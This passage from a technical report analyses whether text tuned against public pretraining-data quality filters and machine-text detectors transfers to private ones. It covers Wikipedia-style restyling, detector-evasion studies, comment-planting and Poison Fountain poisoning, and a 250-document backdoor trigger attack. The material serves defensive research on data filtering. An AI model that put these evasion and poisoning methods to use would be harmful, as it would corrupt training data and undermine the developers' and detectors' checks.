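Li and colleagues do not say whether they left out texts that a service had misclassified before they were altered. If they included those texts, there is no sign of transfer to Amazon's service, which did no worse on altered reviews than on ordinary ones. Much of the high rate for Aylien and ParallelDots would also come from errors they already made on unaltered texts. Perspective is the clearest case of transfer, because it classified 98.7% of the original comments correctly. But Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also had these comments labelled, and the high accuracy suggests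 that Perspective had learned from them or from very similar ones. It is therefore a weak test of transfer between classifiers trained on different labels.

Adversarial IMDB reviews tuned against a surrogate classifier fooled it 87% to 95% of the time. They fooled the researchers' other two classifiers, which were trained on the same IMDB data, 22.9% of the time on average, and five classifiers built by companies 22.7% of the time. On a second set of short movie reviews, the averages were 25.1% and 23.6%. The attack was much less successful on classifiers other than the surrogate, but whether they had the same training data made almost no difference. However, IMDB is a public dataset, so the companies may have trained on it too. Only Facebook's model is known to have had different training data, and the IMDB reviews fooled it 22.4% of the time, close to the 22.7% average for the other four.

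The misspellings help explain why training data mattered so little. Like the rare synonyms discussed earlier, a misspelled insult usually disappears from the input of a classifier that works with whole words, whatever labels it learned from. Human readers still assigned the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts, compared with 95.5% of ordinary texts.

Edits such as misspellings work better against toxicity filters than against quality filters. A toxicity filter rejects a text when it detects signs of toxicity, so hiding those signs is enough to get the text through. A quality filter generally accepts a page only when it detects signs of quality, which misspellings cannot add and may well reduce.

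### Classifiers that agree because the text is toxic

Similar scores from differently trained classifiers can also mean that all of them are right. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) studied how to provoke a chatbot into abusive replies. In 100 simulated conversations, an automated opponent generated several remarks for its third turn and used a toxicity classifier to pick the most toxic one. The team then measured how often three classifiers rated the chatbot's reply toxic: Toxic-bert, from the detoxify project, which also supplied a detector for TaeBench; Perspective; and a safety classifier built for chatbots.

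When the opponent could use only Toxic-bert, Perspective and the safety classifier still rated about as many replies toxic as when the opponent could use all three. Mehrabi and colleagues take this to mean that the attack produced abusive language rather than merely fooling a classifier. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies toxic, close to Perspective's figure, which supports that reading. These replies are not adversarial documents in this report's sense, because their content deserves the label. Similarly, rewritten pages can pass a second filter at a high rate because the rewrites improved them.

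The same study tested a defence that used one classifier to clean up text, and checked the result with that classifier and two others. Whenever Toxic-bert flagged a reply, the defence found the words in the conversation that had provoked it, masked them and generated a new reply. The study applied this to the language model GPT-2 on 100,000 prompts known to draw out toxic text. One round reduced the number of toxic outputs by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to the safety classifier.

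The defence acted only on outputs flagged by Toxic-bert, the least sensitive of the three classifiers. Perspective and the safety classifier also flagged outputs that the defence did not act on. Some of the gap between 81% and 31% therefore comes from another difference in scope, rather than from the improvement failing to transfer. The figures do not show how much of the gap remains for outputs that all three classifiers flagged at the start.

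### How far public quality filters agree

The labels of public quality filters differ more than those of most toxicity classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's are ratings of educational value, while DCLM's only separate reference texts from random web pages. In the single Common Crawl snapshot that Su and colleagues examined, the two filters both rated 1,152,821 documents high. FineWeb-Edu's alone chose another 4,022,294, and DCLM's alone chose 6,184,540. The shared documents are the tenth of all selected documents mentioned earlier. Measured against each filter's own picks, they are a larger share:

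DCLM kept 1,152,821 / (1,152,821 + 4,022,294) ≈ 22% of FineWeb-Edu's picks

FineWeb-Edu kept 1,152,821 / (1,152,821 + 6,184,540) ≈ 16% of DCLM's picks

Both shares are about twice what we would expect if the filters were unrelated. In a separate comparison over 13 snapshots, DCLM's filter marked 11% of the text as high quality and FineWeb-Edu's marked 8%. If the filters were unrelated, DCLM's would keep about 11% of the pages FineWeb-Edu's keeps, and FineWeb-Edu's would keep about 8% of the pages DCLM's keeps. The calculation is rough, because the 11% and 8% are shares of tokens while the overlap counts documents, but it suggests that the filters have a little in common.

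The same filters can also look very similar when measured by agreement over all pages. If they keep 8% and 11% of pages with this overlap, they both reject about 83% and agree on about 85%. Two unrelated filters with the same strictness would agree on about 83%, because each rejects about 90% of pages. This agreement rate is therefore almost useless for comparing strict filters.

Filters that choose different pages can still be equally useful. Models that Su and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu's picks averaged 59.0 on ten tests, and models trained on DCLM's averaged 58.4. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a French and English filter that aims at good writing and meaningful content instead of educational value. Llama 3.1 rated 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, and a small transformer learned to imitate the ratings. They then trained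 1.5-billion-parameter models on four selections of English text. The two best models were trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top 10% of pages by their own filter's score. A developer can therefore change the labels without an obvious loss of quality, at least on these tests.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering ten classifiers and about 3 million documents from 532,628 hosts (roughly, websites). It compares the hosts' typical scores with the share of each host's pages kept by GneissWeb, a filter from IBM Research. The measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two filters put the hosts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Because the sample has only about five pages per host, chance variation would limit even a perfect match to about 0.9. NVIDIA's classifiers reached 0.53 to 0.54, a fastText imitation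 of FineWeb-Edu reached 0.29, and DCLM came out at −0.06, so its ranking of hosts was almost unrelated to GneissWeb's.

Some of that disagreement may come from language. The typical non-English host scored 0.29 on DCLM's classifier, and the typical English host scored only 0.0005. On NVIDIA's quality classifier, the scores were 0.37 for non-English hosts and 0.49 for English ones. Both classifiers were trained on English text. If a mixed-language crawl were ranked by DCLM score, many non-English pages would rank above most English ones, probably for reasons that have little to do with quality. Developers of English corpora usually remove other languages before they apply a quality filter, and the correlation between DCLM and GneissWeb could be higher among the remaining pages. Ostendorff found that restricting the hosts to English changed the correlation between DCLM scores and how well connected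 a host is from −0.083 to +0.064. Language should not explain the low overlap that Su and colleagues found, because their pipeline keeps only English text.

### Why low agreement on ordinary pages does not rule out transfer

The 22% overlap describes how FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's filters sort pages that nobody has tuned. Transfer depends on how the filters' scores respond to an edit, so the overlap doesn't show that a page tuned to pass FineWeb-Edu's filter would usually fail DCLM's.

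An invented example shows the difference. Suppose every page has three properties that vary independently across the web: teaching value t, resemblance to a helpful forum answer r, and tidy style s. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The public and private filters compute

public score = 2t + s

private score = 2r + s

and each keeps its top 10%, which requires a score of about 2.87. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.2, and the private filter keeps about 17% of the public filter's picks. On ordinary pages these filters agree about as little as FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's do.

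Suppose an average page scores 0 on both filters, and its author cannot add teaching value but can polish the style until s = 3. Both scores then rise to 3, and both filters keep the page. If every such page is polished this way, the transfer rate is 100%. Another author might instead find an easy way to fake teaching value and raise t to 1.5. The public score again rises to 3, but the private score stays at 0, so nothing transfers. The filters and their level of agreement are the same in both cases, so the transfer rate depends on which property is easiest to fake and whether both filters reward it.

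The earlier gradient calculation gives a third answer. An attacker who can change all three properties freely and follows the public filter's gradient raises the private score by only a fifth as much as the public one, because the cosine between the two lists of weights is 0.2. The cosine equals the correlation here because the properties are independent and equally variable, and in that special case agreement on ordinary pages predicts the effect of an edit. But someone editing a web page can seldom change every property freely, because style and vocabulary are much easier to change than the truth or usefulness of what the page says. The relevant cosine therefore covers only the properties an attacker can easily change.

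Conversely, classifiers that usually agree can respond differently to an adversarial edit. Well-written pages tend to be informative, so a filter that scores only writing and one that scores only information would often choose the same pages. An edit that improves only the writing would help a page pass the first filter but not the second. The reward models described earlier behaved somewhat like this. They had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data but gave different scores to the answers that one of them had selected.

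Agreement between classifiers on ordinary pages is also weak evidence of how they will score documents unlike anything in their training data. Test questions that have leaked onto the web are a naturally occurring example. Godey and colleagues report that the neural filters developers use to select web text tend to give leaked benchmark samples very high scores, so filtering may increase the share of test questions in a corpus. Exam questions have some educational value and were not written to fool a filter, but the result suggests that filters can favour the same unusual kind of text even when they disagree about most web pages. DCLM gives high scores to pages in languages it was not trained on, which shows that a filter can respond strongly to unfamiliar text for no good reason.

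Neither Su and colleagues nor Ostendorff tuned documents against one filter and tested them on another, so their figures do not include a transfer rate, but they do provide a baseline for one. If tuning made a rejected page no more acceptable to DCLM than a typical FineWeb-Edu pick, DCLM would keep it about 22% of the time. A transfer rate well above that would suggest that the tuning added something that raises scores on both filters. A rate near 11%, which is DCLM's rate for pages in general, would suggest that the tuning exploited something peculiar to FineWeb-Edu's filter. The experiment would also need neutral rewrites of the same pages for comparison, since DCLM may give higher scores to any page that has been tidied up.

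## Restyling whole documents to raise quality scores

An author can rewrite a whole page instead of swapping or misspelling a few words. Such a rewrite keeps the page's claims, changes only how it presents them, and requires no access to a filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much this raises the scores of three public quality filters. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the corpus from which Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu, and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. The model had to keep every fact, add none and stay close to the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu filter and the two filters NVIDIA trained on ratings from Mixtral and Nemotron-4.

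| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise | Rewritten pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The 6% for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper, while the abstract gives about 7% for the same filter. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the abstract may give the Mixtral filter's figure by mistake. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to all pages or only to those the filter had rejected, but this matters little because the filter rejects more than 90% of pages.

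Six percent is a large share, since the FineWeb-Edu filter kept only about 7.5% of Hugging Face's own held-out pages. If the 100,000 pages are similar, restyling all of them would raise the share kept to about 13%, minus any pages whose scores fell below the threshold. The paper does not count those pages. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu still let in about 1% of the rewritten pages, the worst result of the three filters, although its mean score had risen least.

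The effect varies a lot from page to page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give FineWeb-Edu scores for three examples. The score of a classroom exercise on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. A blogger's invitation to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, well short of the threshold. A customer's notes on a cup of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the filter would keep the page. The new version has a heading and refers to "a user" where the customer had written "I", but it is no more educational than the original.

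Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also used FineWeb-Edu to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas before and after rewriting. The average score rose in every area. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original page.

### The annotator model as a possible cause

The filters' preference for encyclopedic prose could have come from the annotator models' ratings. To check, the researchers had three master's students rate each of 100 pages by the criteria Hugging Face gave its annotator model. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a close relative of the model behind FineWeb-Edu's labels. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that a significant part of the filters' weakness comes from the annotator model. If so, a private filter trained on ratings from the same model would have the same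 weakness, whatever its architecture.

The 0.77 is less informative than it looks, partly because of how they chose the pages. They started from pages whose filter scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled from these so that the annotator model's ratings were spread evenly over the scale. High ratings are rare on the web, so a page with a high rating is more likely to be overrated than underrated. On average, people will therefore rate a sample with many such pages lower than the model does, even if the model is unbiased over the web as a whole.

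A general tendency to rate too high would also be harmless here. If Llama rated every page 0.77 points too high, a developer could raise the threshold by 0.77 and keep the same pages. A style bias means the annotator model overrates encyclopedic pages more than others. Detecting it would require both the model and people to rate the original and the rewrite. If only the model's ratings rose, the bias would come from the annotator. The paper reports no such comparison.

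Hugging Face's instructions also explicitly rewarded style. A page could earn the second point even if it was disorganised and incoherent, but the third point required coherence and the fourth required "a clear and consistent writing style". An annotator model that followed these instructions would rate a tidied page higher, so part of the rise reflects what the developers asked for.

Other evidence fits a preference for encyclopedic text but doesn't show whether the preference is for its style or its subjects. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting text from Wikipedia and academic papers, while models trained on FineWeb were better at predicting general web text and social media. But FineWeb-Edu also has more pages about history and education and fewer about business, entertainment and travel, which would produce some of the same result even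 without a preference for encyclopedic style.

### Training value after a rewrite

A restyled page counts as an adversarial document if it doesn't deserve its new score. One way to test this is to train models on such pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on different corpora and averaged their scores over 12 tests. Training on pages that FineWeb-Edu rates 4 or 5 gave an average of 11.82, compared with 8.83 for pages it rates 0 or 1, so the rating does track training value. Replacing half of the highly rated pages with Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages raised the average to 13.14, but DCLM's selection of ordinary web pages gave a higher average, 13.77.

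Those rewrites started from good pages. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewrites of weaker ones. They added NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style versions of medium-quality pages to the top tenth of a crawl. The average score over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.289 to 0.285 for models with 1 billion parameters and from 0.362 to 0.360 for models with 3 billion. A mix with fewer rewrites reached 0.368 at the larger size. Restyling mediocre pages therefore seems to add little, and filters probably score the restyled pages too highly. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different rewriting models and baselines.

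None of these experiments checked whether a page was true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) comes closer, reporting that DCLM's fastText filter scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain, a collection of text meant to spoil training data, above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also compared published sets of poisoned text with clean counterparts and found that the shares surviving a developer's filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The gibberish that NVIDIA's quality classifier caught in the *Winter Soldier* test was easier to spot. These filters appear to respond to the quality of a page's writing and hardly at all to its accuracy.

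### What the three scores say about transfer

The Wikipedia experiment gives only indirect support for the claim that a page made for one filter passes others, though it is often the first evidence people would cite. Nobody tuned a page against any of the filters, so there is no surrogate and no transfer rate. In effect, the study has the neutral-rewrite control but no attack to compare it with. Between 5% and 7% of pages cross a threshold after an untuned rewrite. A future study would have to show that tuned pages cross more often than that on a filter not used in the tuning.

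The paper also reports the share of pages that newly passed each filter separately, 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for the Mixtral filter. Anywhere from none to all of the pages that newly passed FineWeb-Edu could also have newly passed the Mixtral filter. The researchers could work out the overlap from scores they already have.

Transfer between the three filters would probably be high, because they share one backbone and differ only in the weights they apply to its output. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 detectors of faked images in all 3,540 ordered pairs. Attacks transferred more often between detectors with the same backbone or the same training data, and which of these mattered more depended on the attack.

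In the experiment, changing the annotator model alone did not remove the effect. All three filters scored the encyclopedic version higher, although each was trained on a different model's ratings. The two NVIDIA filters' scores rose a tenth of a point more than FineWeb-Edu's, but this difference may mean little because some filters' scores may be more spread out than others'.

There are only hints that restyling a document raises its score from a fastText filter. Many of the positive examples used to train these filters were written by language models. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a fastText filter whose 200,000 positive examples include 190,000 synthetic textbooks, stories and articles written by Mixtral. The OpenHermes instructions used for DCLM's filter are also synthetic. A language model's rewrite may therefore resemble the positive examples in ways unrelated to the page's content. However,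 DCLM's positive examples also include Reddit answers, which read nothing like Wikipedia.

Nguyen and colleagues did filter rewritten pages with fastText, though for another purpose. They had Llama 3.3 70B improve every page in a pool, then trained a fastText filter to tell DCLM's reference texts from random rewrites and kept the top tenth. Because all the candidates were rewrites, none could gain an advantage just by being one. About 82% of the rewrites they kept came from pages outside DCLM's original top tenth. If that figure counts documents, it means that the filter kept

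0.082 / 0.90 ≈ 9% of the rewrites of rejected pages

0.018 / 0.10 = 18% of the rewrites of accepted pages

Pages that were good before rewriting were still twice as likely to be selected afterwards, so rewriting did not remove the original differences. But the overall pass rate was fixed in advance at 10%, so these percentages don't show how many of the rewrites DCLM's unmodified filter would have accepted.

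The missing experiment would start with pages that several filters all reject. Each page would get a neutral rewrite and a version tuned against one public filter, and people would check that both versions kept the original's content. The experimenter would then score all the versions on a retrained copy of the public filter, one with a different annotator model, one with a different backbone, and a fastText filter. Each filter's threshold would be set to keep the same share of the crawl. Godey and colleagues already used much of the necessary setup in their work on leaked test questions. They hid 35 benchmark documents among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked the whole collection with two fastText filters and two transformer filters, which placed the hidden documents at different ranks. Replacing the benchmark documents with restyled and tuned pages would measure what the Wikipedia experiment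 leaves open.

### Text tuned against detectors of machine writing

The closest experiments that tuned whole texts against a classifier used detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) tuned a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so that a surrogate detector would score its writing as more human. They then tested the writing on other detectors.

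They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector ranks the human text as more machine-like more often than not. Each row of the table shows results for the same writing on six detectors.

| Tuned against | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log probability | Log rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
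|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Log rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

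The six detectors form three pairs. The RoBERTa models learned from examples of human and machine text. Log probability and log rank measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model. DetectGPT and DetectLLM measure how much that predictability drops when someone slightly rewords the text. Transfer is strong within each pair. For example, tuning against RoBERTa-large cut RoBERTa-base's performance from 0.78 to 0.55, almost as much as tuning against RoBERTa-base itself did.

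Transfer is uneven across pairs of detectors. Writing tuned against a RoBERTa detector had no effect on DetectGPT or DetectLLM, and writing tuned against those two became slightly easier for the RoBERTa detectors to catch. Yet tuning against log rank fooled both RoBERTa detectors more than tuning against either RoBERTa detector did, although the methods have little in common. There is good reason to expect transfer between detectors that share a mechanism, but it can also happen between detectors that don't.

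Commercial detectors showed the same pattern. Originality, which also uses a RoBERTa-like model, fell from 0.99 to 0.69 on writing tuned against RoBERTa-large, while GPTZero, Winston and Sapling changed by 0.07 or less, and two of them rose. The paper's text gives an average fall of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but its table shows about half that, all of it due to Originality. Nicks and colleagues also noticed that the detectors that were easiest to fool made poor surrogates. Tuning against Winston lowered its score to 0.20, but the median commercial detector did slightly better on the same writing than before, as one would expect if the tuning had exploited a quirk of Winston's.

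Later studies mostly agree. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tuned three newer language models against FastDetectGPT. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, and that of Binoculars, which also relies on a language model's word probabilities, fell from 0.66 to 0.34. A detector that compares the meaning of texts stayed at 0.66, and one that compares writing style stayed at 0.96, though the style detector had the advantage of 100 samples from the untuned version of each model. The team then built a paraphraser to imitate a particular person's style as well as avoid detection, and it fooled the style detector on single texts.

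In *MASH* (2026), attacks tuned against two RoBERTa-based detectors also worked on Binoculars, but attacks tuned against Binoculars did not work on the RoBERTa-based detectors. *AuthorMist* (2025) reports the strongest transfer. A model trained against Originality evaded a set of commercial and open detectors 95% of the time on average. This average shows transfer only to the extent that the detectors caught text from the untuned model.

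These studies are closer to restyling than the word-swap experiments are, because tuning changes the style of the whole text. They differ from an attack on a quality filter because the tuned model writes a new text each time, so there is no fixed content to score. The writing may also get worse, as human judges preferred the untuned model's writing 61% of the time in a comparison of 182 pairs. Detectors also differ from quality filters, because a detector's verdict depends only on who wrote the text, while a quality filter may be right to give a better-written page a higher score.

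### Long documents and short windows

The word-level transfer rates reported earlier come mostly from texts much shorter than a web page. Word swaps have less effect in longer texts, but restyling does not weaken in the same way because it changes every sentence.

Suppose a filter scores a page by averaging points for its words, and a rewrite adds 0.1 points per word on average, with a standard deviation of 1 from word to word. On a page of n words, the average gain is 0.1 with a random error of 1/√n. At 25 words, the error is 0.2, twice the gain, so the rewrite will often raise the score on one filter and lower it on another. At 400 words, the error is 0.05, and the score will nearly always rise on both filters if both reward the style. Transfer then depends much more on whether the filters reward the same style than on how each scores particular words. In practice the error shrinks more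 slowly, because words on a page are related.

The detector experiments include a rough test of this kind of averaging. Nicks and colleagues measured RoBERTa-large on writing of about 120 tokens and again on writing about twice as long. Its AUROC on untuned writing rose from 0.84 to 0.92. After tuning, it rose only from 0.63 to 0.67, and the team concluded that length has little effect once a model has been tuned. If each token adds a little independent evidence and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

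AUROC = Φ(c√n)

where n is the number of tokens, c is the strength of the evidence per token and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling n should then raise 0.84 to 0.92 and 0.63 to 0.68, very close to both measurements. On this reading, length helps the detector just as much as before, but the tuned writing carries only a third as much evidence per token. It would have to be about nine times as long, or roughly 1,100 tokens, to be as detectable as the untuned writing was at 120. Four measurements can't confirm the model, but Rivera Soto and colleagues found something similar. Their paraphraser fooled every detector on a single text, and detection recovered as the number of texts available from the same source grew.

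*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared nine detectors on two collections of text and found that text length and the language model that wrote the text shifted the detectors' results more than any attack did. False accusations against human writers were concentrated in short texts. A transfer rate measured on short texts may therefore poorly predict the rate on long ones, even for the same classifiers.

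Many quality filters score only part of a long page. The backbone of FineWeb-Edu and the two NVIDIA filters takes at most 512 tokens, so the rest of a longer page does not affect the score unless a developer splits the page into pieces. A fastText filter averages over every word, so the two kinds of filter may score different text even when given the same page.

Developers can also apply the same filter weights in different ways. To compare whole corpora, *It's All Training* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu to score up to four 512-token windows of each document and averaged the results. If a page's four windows scored 3.2, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, a developer who scored only the first would get 3.2 and keep the page, while one who averaged all four would get 2.3 and drop it.

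Wikipedia articles usually open with a summary, so rewriting a page in that style may move its most informative material to the top, where a filter with a short window will read it. This reordering could account for some of the rise in quality scores that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured on longer pages. Scoring every window of the original and the rewrite would separate the effect of reordering from the effect of style. It would also show whether a rewrite that passes a filter with a short window still passes one that reads to the end.

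## Whether a private filter protects its developer

The argument for training a private filter has five steps:

1. Nobody outside the company can submit a page to the private filter and see its score.
2. An attacker therefore has to tune pages against a public filter.
3. The developer trained the private filter differently from the public one.
4. The more the training of two filters differs, the less often a page tuned against one passes the other.
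5. Few tuned pages therefore enter the corpus, so the developer is safer than it would be with the public filter.

Most of the experiments described so far concern the claim that adversarial documents transfer less well the more the classifiers' training differs. They support it for older classifiers and short texts, although transfer fell sharply under one of the two attacks Yuan and colleagues used and only slightly under the other. The rest of the argument depends on how developers build filters in practice and how many documents an attacker needs.

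### Keeping a filter secret

Someone who edits a web page gets no score back from a private filter. Any feedback would come much later, from the behaviour of a model trained on the crawl.

Even if the developer hides the filter's weights, publishing the filtered corpus lets outsiders see which pages the filter kept and train an imitation on them. Su and colleagues released both their classifiers and a dataset sorted by quality level. Pal and Tople needed little data to train a stand-in for a news classifier that had kept its public word vectors frozen. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out that developers of open models publish their data sources and filtering tools, which could help an attacker, though nobody has yet measured how much.

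### What developers disclose about their filters

Some developers use a public filter unchanged. According to Godey and colleagues, the Allen Institute for AI filtered the training data of its open model OLMo 2 with the DCLM classifier, after using a different fastText classifier for OLMo 1. A page tuned to pass DCLM would get through that stage without having to transfer to another classifier. For Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3, the institute used a fastText quality classifier with a separate threshold for each topic, and released that classifier too.

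Companies that train their own filters often start from public components. NVIDIA left FineWeb-Edu out of its ensemble because of licensing, not secrecy. The replacement classifiers it released reuse Hugging Face's pages and backbone.

IBM's filter for *GneissWeb* has a different design but similar origins. IBM had Mixtral 8x22B rate 600,000 FineWeb pages, using a prompt that shares most of its instructions with FineWeb-Edu's. The same model was the annotator for one of NVIDIA's filters. The IBM filter's negative examples and a small part of its positive ones came from those 600,000 ratings. IBM runs the filter alongside the public DCLM classifier and also checks each page's readability and how it divides into tokens, with thresholds that vary by subject. An outsider is less likely to have tuned a page for these checks, but IBM has published the recipe.

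Developers working in languages other than English have had less to copy. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini note that the multilingual version of FineWeb has no educational scores outside English. They trained three BERT-based classifiers to score Portuguese text for education, science and toxicity, citing FineWeb's educational scoring as the precedent. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues adapted FineWeb's hand-written rules for an Arabic corpus and then added Arabic-specific models. An attacker may have no good public surrogate for such a filter. But Graf and colleagues warn that a language with little web text is easier to saturate with poisoned pages.

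Much less is known about the filters of closed developers. *GneissWeb* says that the pretraining datasets of Llama 3 and Mixtral are inaccessible and that their makers have revealed little about how they made them. Almeida and colleagues report that Qwen's developers combined rules with neural selection but did not publish details of the neural part. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, state that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

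The evidence that developers reuse free pages and prompts comes from those who chose to publish, and their filters are not private. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secretive company did the same to save work or started from scratch.

The effect of reuse depends on which part of the public filter a developer reuses. Filters with the same frozen backbone are likely to respond similarly to an edit, and filters trained on labels from the same annotator model may share its bias toward encyclopedic prose. If a developer reuses only the pages, and has them labelled by a different standard for a different kind of model, its filter has much less in common with the public one. The third step of the argument can therefore be true of a particular filter, but it does not follow just because a company trained the filter itself.

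### Text tuned against several filters, or none

An attacker can tune text against several surrogate classifiers at once. In older experiments, text tuned this way transferred better than text tuned against one classifier. Several quality filters are free to download and could serve as surrogates. The developer can download them too and test its own filter on text tuned against all of them.

Keeping a filter private gives less protection against text that nobody tuned to evade a filter. One example is the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a manual check of 322 of these documents, which found errors such as false facts or broken logic in 219 (68%). The paper then tests the service's output on reconstructions of public filtering pipelines, alongside raw web pages and genuine technical documentation.

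| Share kept | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM pipeline removed the most poisoned text because it rejects nearly everything, keeping only 0.2% of raw pages and 0.2% of genuine documentation. Raw pages do badly partly because only 28% of them are in English. A single hand-written rule about format accounted for most of the poisoned text that the pipelines removed, and it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. None of the pipelines removed text because it contained errors. Code from the same service passed a public code-filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub.

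The pipelines tested were all public, so the results do not show how well a private filter would work. But a private filter that also scores writing quality would probably keep a well-written false page, however different its weights, because such a page does not rely on a quirk of one classifier to pass.

Graf and colleagues studied another route that needs no tuning, in which an attacker leaves comments on other people's web pages. The filter scores the whole page, so the comment benefits from whatever surrounds it. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and followed the pages through the Dolma 3 pipeline:

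| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes hand-written rules | 28.8% |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Of the last three stages, the quality classifier removed the smallest share of pages. Together, those stages kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The classifier's decisions evidently depended mostly on the page and little on the comment. Keeping the classifier secret would have changed nothing, because nobody had tuned anything against it.

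### Several filters on one corpus

Developers often combine filters, and some ways of combining them cancel the advantage of keeping one private. NVIDIA gives each page the highest of three grades, one of which comes from the public DCLM filter. Even if NVIDIA had kept its other two filters secret, a page tuned to reach DCLM's top grade would still have received the top grade overall.

For a page already tuned to pass the public filter, the two possible rules give

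chance of entry if either filter may accept = 1

chance of entry if both must accept = transfer rate to the private filter

The second rule is safer, but it discards more text. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM agree on only about a tenth of the pages that at least one of them rates high, so a developer that required both to accept a page would lose the other nine-tenths. Su and colleagues chose the first rule because they wanted more text. The low agreement also means that a developer cannot treat disagreement between a public and a private filter as a sign of attack, since it is normal for most ordinary pages.

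NVIDIA's pipeline also makes fooling a classifier more valuable because it exempts highly rated pages from its hand-written rules. Su and colleagues introduced the exemption after finding that the rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu rated high. The resulting model scored 57.5% on MMLU, compared with 54.1% when the rules applied to every page. A page that earns a high rating by deception therefore also escapes the rules, which removed most of the bad text in the Poison Fountain test.

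### The figure of 250 documents

A low transfer rate protects a developer only if too few documents get through to do damage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

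Souly and colleagues put those documents straight into the training data without a quality filter, and named filtering before training as a defence for future work to explore. The 250 is therefore the number that must survive filtering, and an attacker may have to publish more. The documents would have been easy to catch, because each consisted of a short passage of ordinary text, the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. NVIDIA's public quality classifier rejected all the poisoned documents in the *Winter Soldier* test, which were similarly incoherent. Bouaziz and colleagues also suggest checking perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. That would probably catch random tokens too, but it would not help against fluent text. Poison Fountain's output had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's ordinary pages (31 against 42).

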